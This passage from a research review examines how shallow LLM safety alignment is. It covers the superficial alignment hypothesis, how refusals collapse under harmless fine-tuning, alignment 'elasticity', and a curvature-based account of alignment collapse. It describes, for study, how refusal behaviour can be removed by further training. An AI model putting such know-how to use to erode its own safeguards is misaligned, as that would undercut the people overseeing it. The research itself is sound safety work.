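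By Qi and colleagues' definition, this model's safety is no longer confined to the first few tokens. But it still depends on a fairly short span of text, and changing the decision changes the reply. Safety that depends on such a short span can still be robust, at least against the scripted conversations in these tests. Ma and colleagues do not establish how the model would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

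*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a reasoning model that diverges from its base model more evenly across the response. On safety prompts, the divergence stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer. It stays low on general prompts, which rules out a change of style that affects every response. But high divergence only shows that a model writes differently, so whether it stays safe has to be tested separately.

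### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Qi and colleagues relate their result to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment selects a style and format. The original evidence came from LIMA, where fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a small dataset can have a large effect.

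In 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the hypothesis by looking for short programs that adapt a pretrained model to a task. A program could contain a prompt, compressed training examples or compressed LoRA weights. Its length included everything except the model and standard software libraries.

On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored at most 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7B model's English-to-French score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The best instruction-following scores required programs of more than a megabyte. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may reach the same scores.

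These results support the idea that a pretrained model needs little extra information to do well on many tasks, but they don't rule out that post-training adds something else. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get a mathematics score of at most 58.4% from the pretrained SmolLM3 3B, compared with 82.8% from its post-trained version. They suggest that post-training mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach, because the post-trained models needed almost no further adaptation. But post-training had included training data for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test, so the models may also have learned something new.

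Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, use a stricter definition, counting knowledge as superficial only if a model can gain it by retraining its output layer alone. Much of what alignment added in their experiments was superficial in this sense, and most of it concerned how responses are organised, especially at the start. For example, opening with "To find" led the model into a step-by-step solution, which made its answers more accurate. But on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, retraining the output layer wasn't enough.

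Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to the output layer, and that training only this layer gives neither short programs nor high scores. The two results are compatible, because a change can reach well beyond the output layer and still take little information to specify. The finding that tiny updates are enough in reinforcement learning also suggests this.

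Critics object that performance doesn't plateau after a little training, and this still counts against the original wording. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly helped, which suggests that further gains need far more information.

*EvalSafetyGap* concludes that studies of fine-tuning and refusal don't establish that post-training affects only style or leaves reasoning unchanged.

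### What later training undoes

Fine-tuning an aligned model for another purpose can weaken its refusals, even if the new data are harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in several model families in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Refusals sometimes almost disappeared after a small amount of harmless training, while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%.

The damage was also easy to repair. A few safety examples restored refusal, and starting responses with a fixed refusal phrase cut harmful responses by 50% without any training. In one fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. So later training can remove a behaviour without erasing what the model learned.

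In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term elasticity for a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour. In their experiments, further training undid alignment quickly at first and then more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. They attribute it to the pretraining data being far larger than the alignment data. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they also found that training to reverse alignment gave a lower loss than training to align. This is weaker evidence if the two kinds of training used different target texts, since some texts are easier to predict than others.

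### The geometry of alignment collapse

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask why harmless training should affect safety. They use the same approximation as the Three-Gate Theory, so a small weight change Δ reduces alignment by about ½ΔᵀFΔ. Here the sensitivity matrix F (the Fisher matrix) is measured on safety-related text. They assume that only d directions matter much, each with an eigenvalue of F of at least λ. In a model with n weights, a random update would put about d/n of its squared length in those directions. With a thousand sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one part in a million.

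Springer and colleagues' answer is that training follows a curved path. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss and H its matrix of second derivatives. After training for a time t, the weights have changed by

Δ(t) = −t g + ½ t² H g + …

Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. If that component has length γ, the weights move by ½γt² in the sensitive directions, and the alignment loss is at least about

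½ λ (½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this by 16, so a model's safety could seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

Springer and colleagues call this degradation inevitable, but that is true only if their conditions hold. They didn't measure the curvature term behind γ because it would take too much computation. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ also leaves out terms of order t³, which are larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the fourth-power law holds only if those terms cancel.

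Their experiments tested other parts of the theory. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and used F to estimate how strongly each weight update affected the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the more damaging datasets mostly had higher scores, but they found no clear relationship when they used LoRA. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so part of the relationship may only show that larger updates do more damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that weights drift steadily towards unsafe directions during harmless fine-tuning, which fits a gradual process but doesn't test the fourth power.

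Guo and colleagues found that, in most layers, the largest eigenvalues of their version of F were about 100 times smaller in an aligned model than in the base model. Alignment had therefore made the surroundings flatter, which seems to conflict with the theory. Harmless fine-tuning then raised the largest eigenvalue 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, and they see this increase as the reason refusal breaks.

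The rise in F's eigenvalues could equally be a result of the loss of refusal. Guo and colleagues computed F from the gradients of refusal responses, and these gradients shrink as refusals become more probable. When the probability of a token rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the squared gradient on its score falls by a factor of 2,500. Safety training would therefore lower the eigenvalues simply by making refusals more probable, and anything that made refusals less probable would raise them again.

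### Matching tests to senses of "shallow"

Each sense of "shallow" needs its own behavioural test, and for most of them a link with dimensionality is weak or untested.

| Sense | Behavioural test | Does a dimensionality measure predict the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Few tokens | Compare the aligned and base models token by token, and check whether a response that starts badly returns to a refusal | Apparently untested |
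| Small weight change | Shrink the update or limit its trainable parameters, and see how much of the behaviour remains | Parameter-space intrinsic dimension is itself the result of such a test, but mostly for tasks other than refusal |
| Few directions | Keep or remove a few directions, and see whether refusal changes | The test itself gives a number of directions, but that number says little about the other senses |
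| Easily reversed | Train further, repeat the safety tests, and see how much training restores the behaviour | Some evidence for measures of the weight update, none for the effective rank of hidden states |

No study appears to have both measured the effective rank or intrinsic dimension of hidden states and run one of these depth tests on the same checkpoints. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through Tülu's post-training, but they measured behaviour there on mathematics problems.

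Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest in *LoX*, though they analyse weight updates instead of hidden states. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on four amounts of preference data. In the model trained on the most data, the six leading singular directions of each weight update were enough to match the full update's safety to within one percentage point. They call this number the "effective rank", but it is unrelated to the entropy-based measure of the same name.

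They then fine-tuned all four models on GSM8K and measured how much of the total weight change still lay in the leading directions of the safety update. Models that kept a larger share in those directions also stayed safer. After fine-tuning, 33% of responses to harmful requests were harmful in the model trained on the least preference data, compared with 15% in the model trained on the most. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, found that models with more alignment data deteriorated faster, but they fine-tuned on contrary examples instead of mathematics.

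A correlation across four models is weak evidence, especially when the models also differ in how much safety training they had. Perin and colleagues' intervention is more convincing. They strengthened the six leading directions before fine-tuning on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and this reduced the rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning from 52% to 7%. The result shows that those directions affect how well safety lasts, but not that an update with fewer directions is easier to reverse.

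Guo and colleagues' results bear more directly on that question. They estimated that F had a rank of 8 for refusals and 11 for science answers, and fine-tuning damaged refusals more. But they measured these ranks in the base model, before safety training. Refusals also resemble each other more than science answers do, which alone would lower their rank. With only two behaviours, any difference between them would appear to predict which one fine-tuning damaged more.

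Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, measured hidden states and refusals in three guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems. They scored how well the hidden states separate harmful from harmless prompts, which isn't a measure of dimensionality. After harmless fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% and its separation score fell to zero. But all of its outputs were ambiguous, so the training may have broken the whole model. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5% while its separation score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, but WildGuard's behaviour clearly got worse while its geometry appeared intact.

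In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) directly reduced the number of dimensions available to part of a model's computation and retrained the model, which made it harder to manipulate through its hidden states. This limited how many dimensions the model could use but did not determine how many it used, and the retraining may account for some of the improvement. One version could also no longer do many tasks unlike those in its retraining data, so the narrower model may have been safer partly because it could do less.
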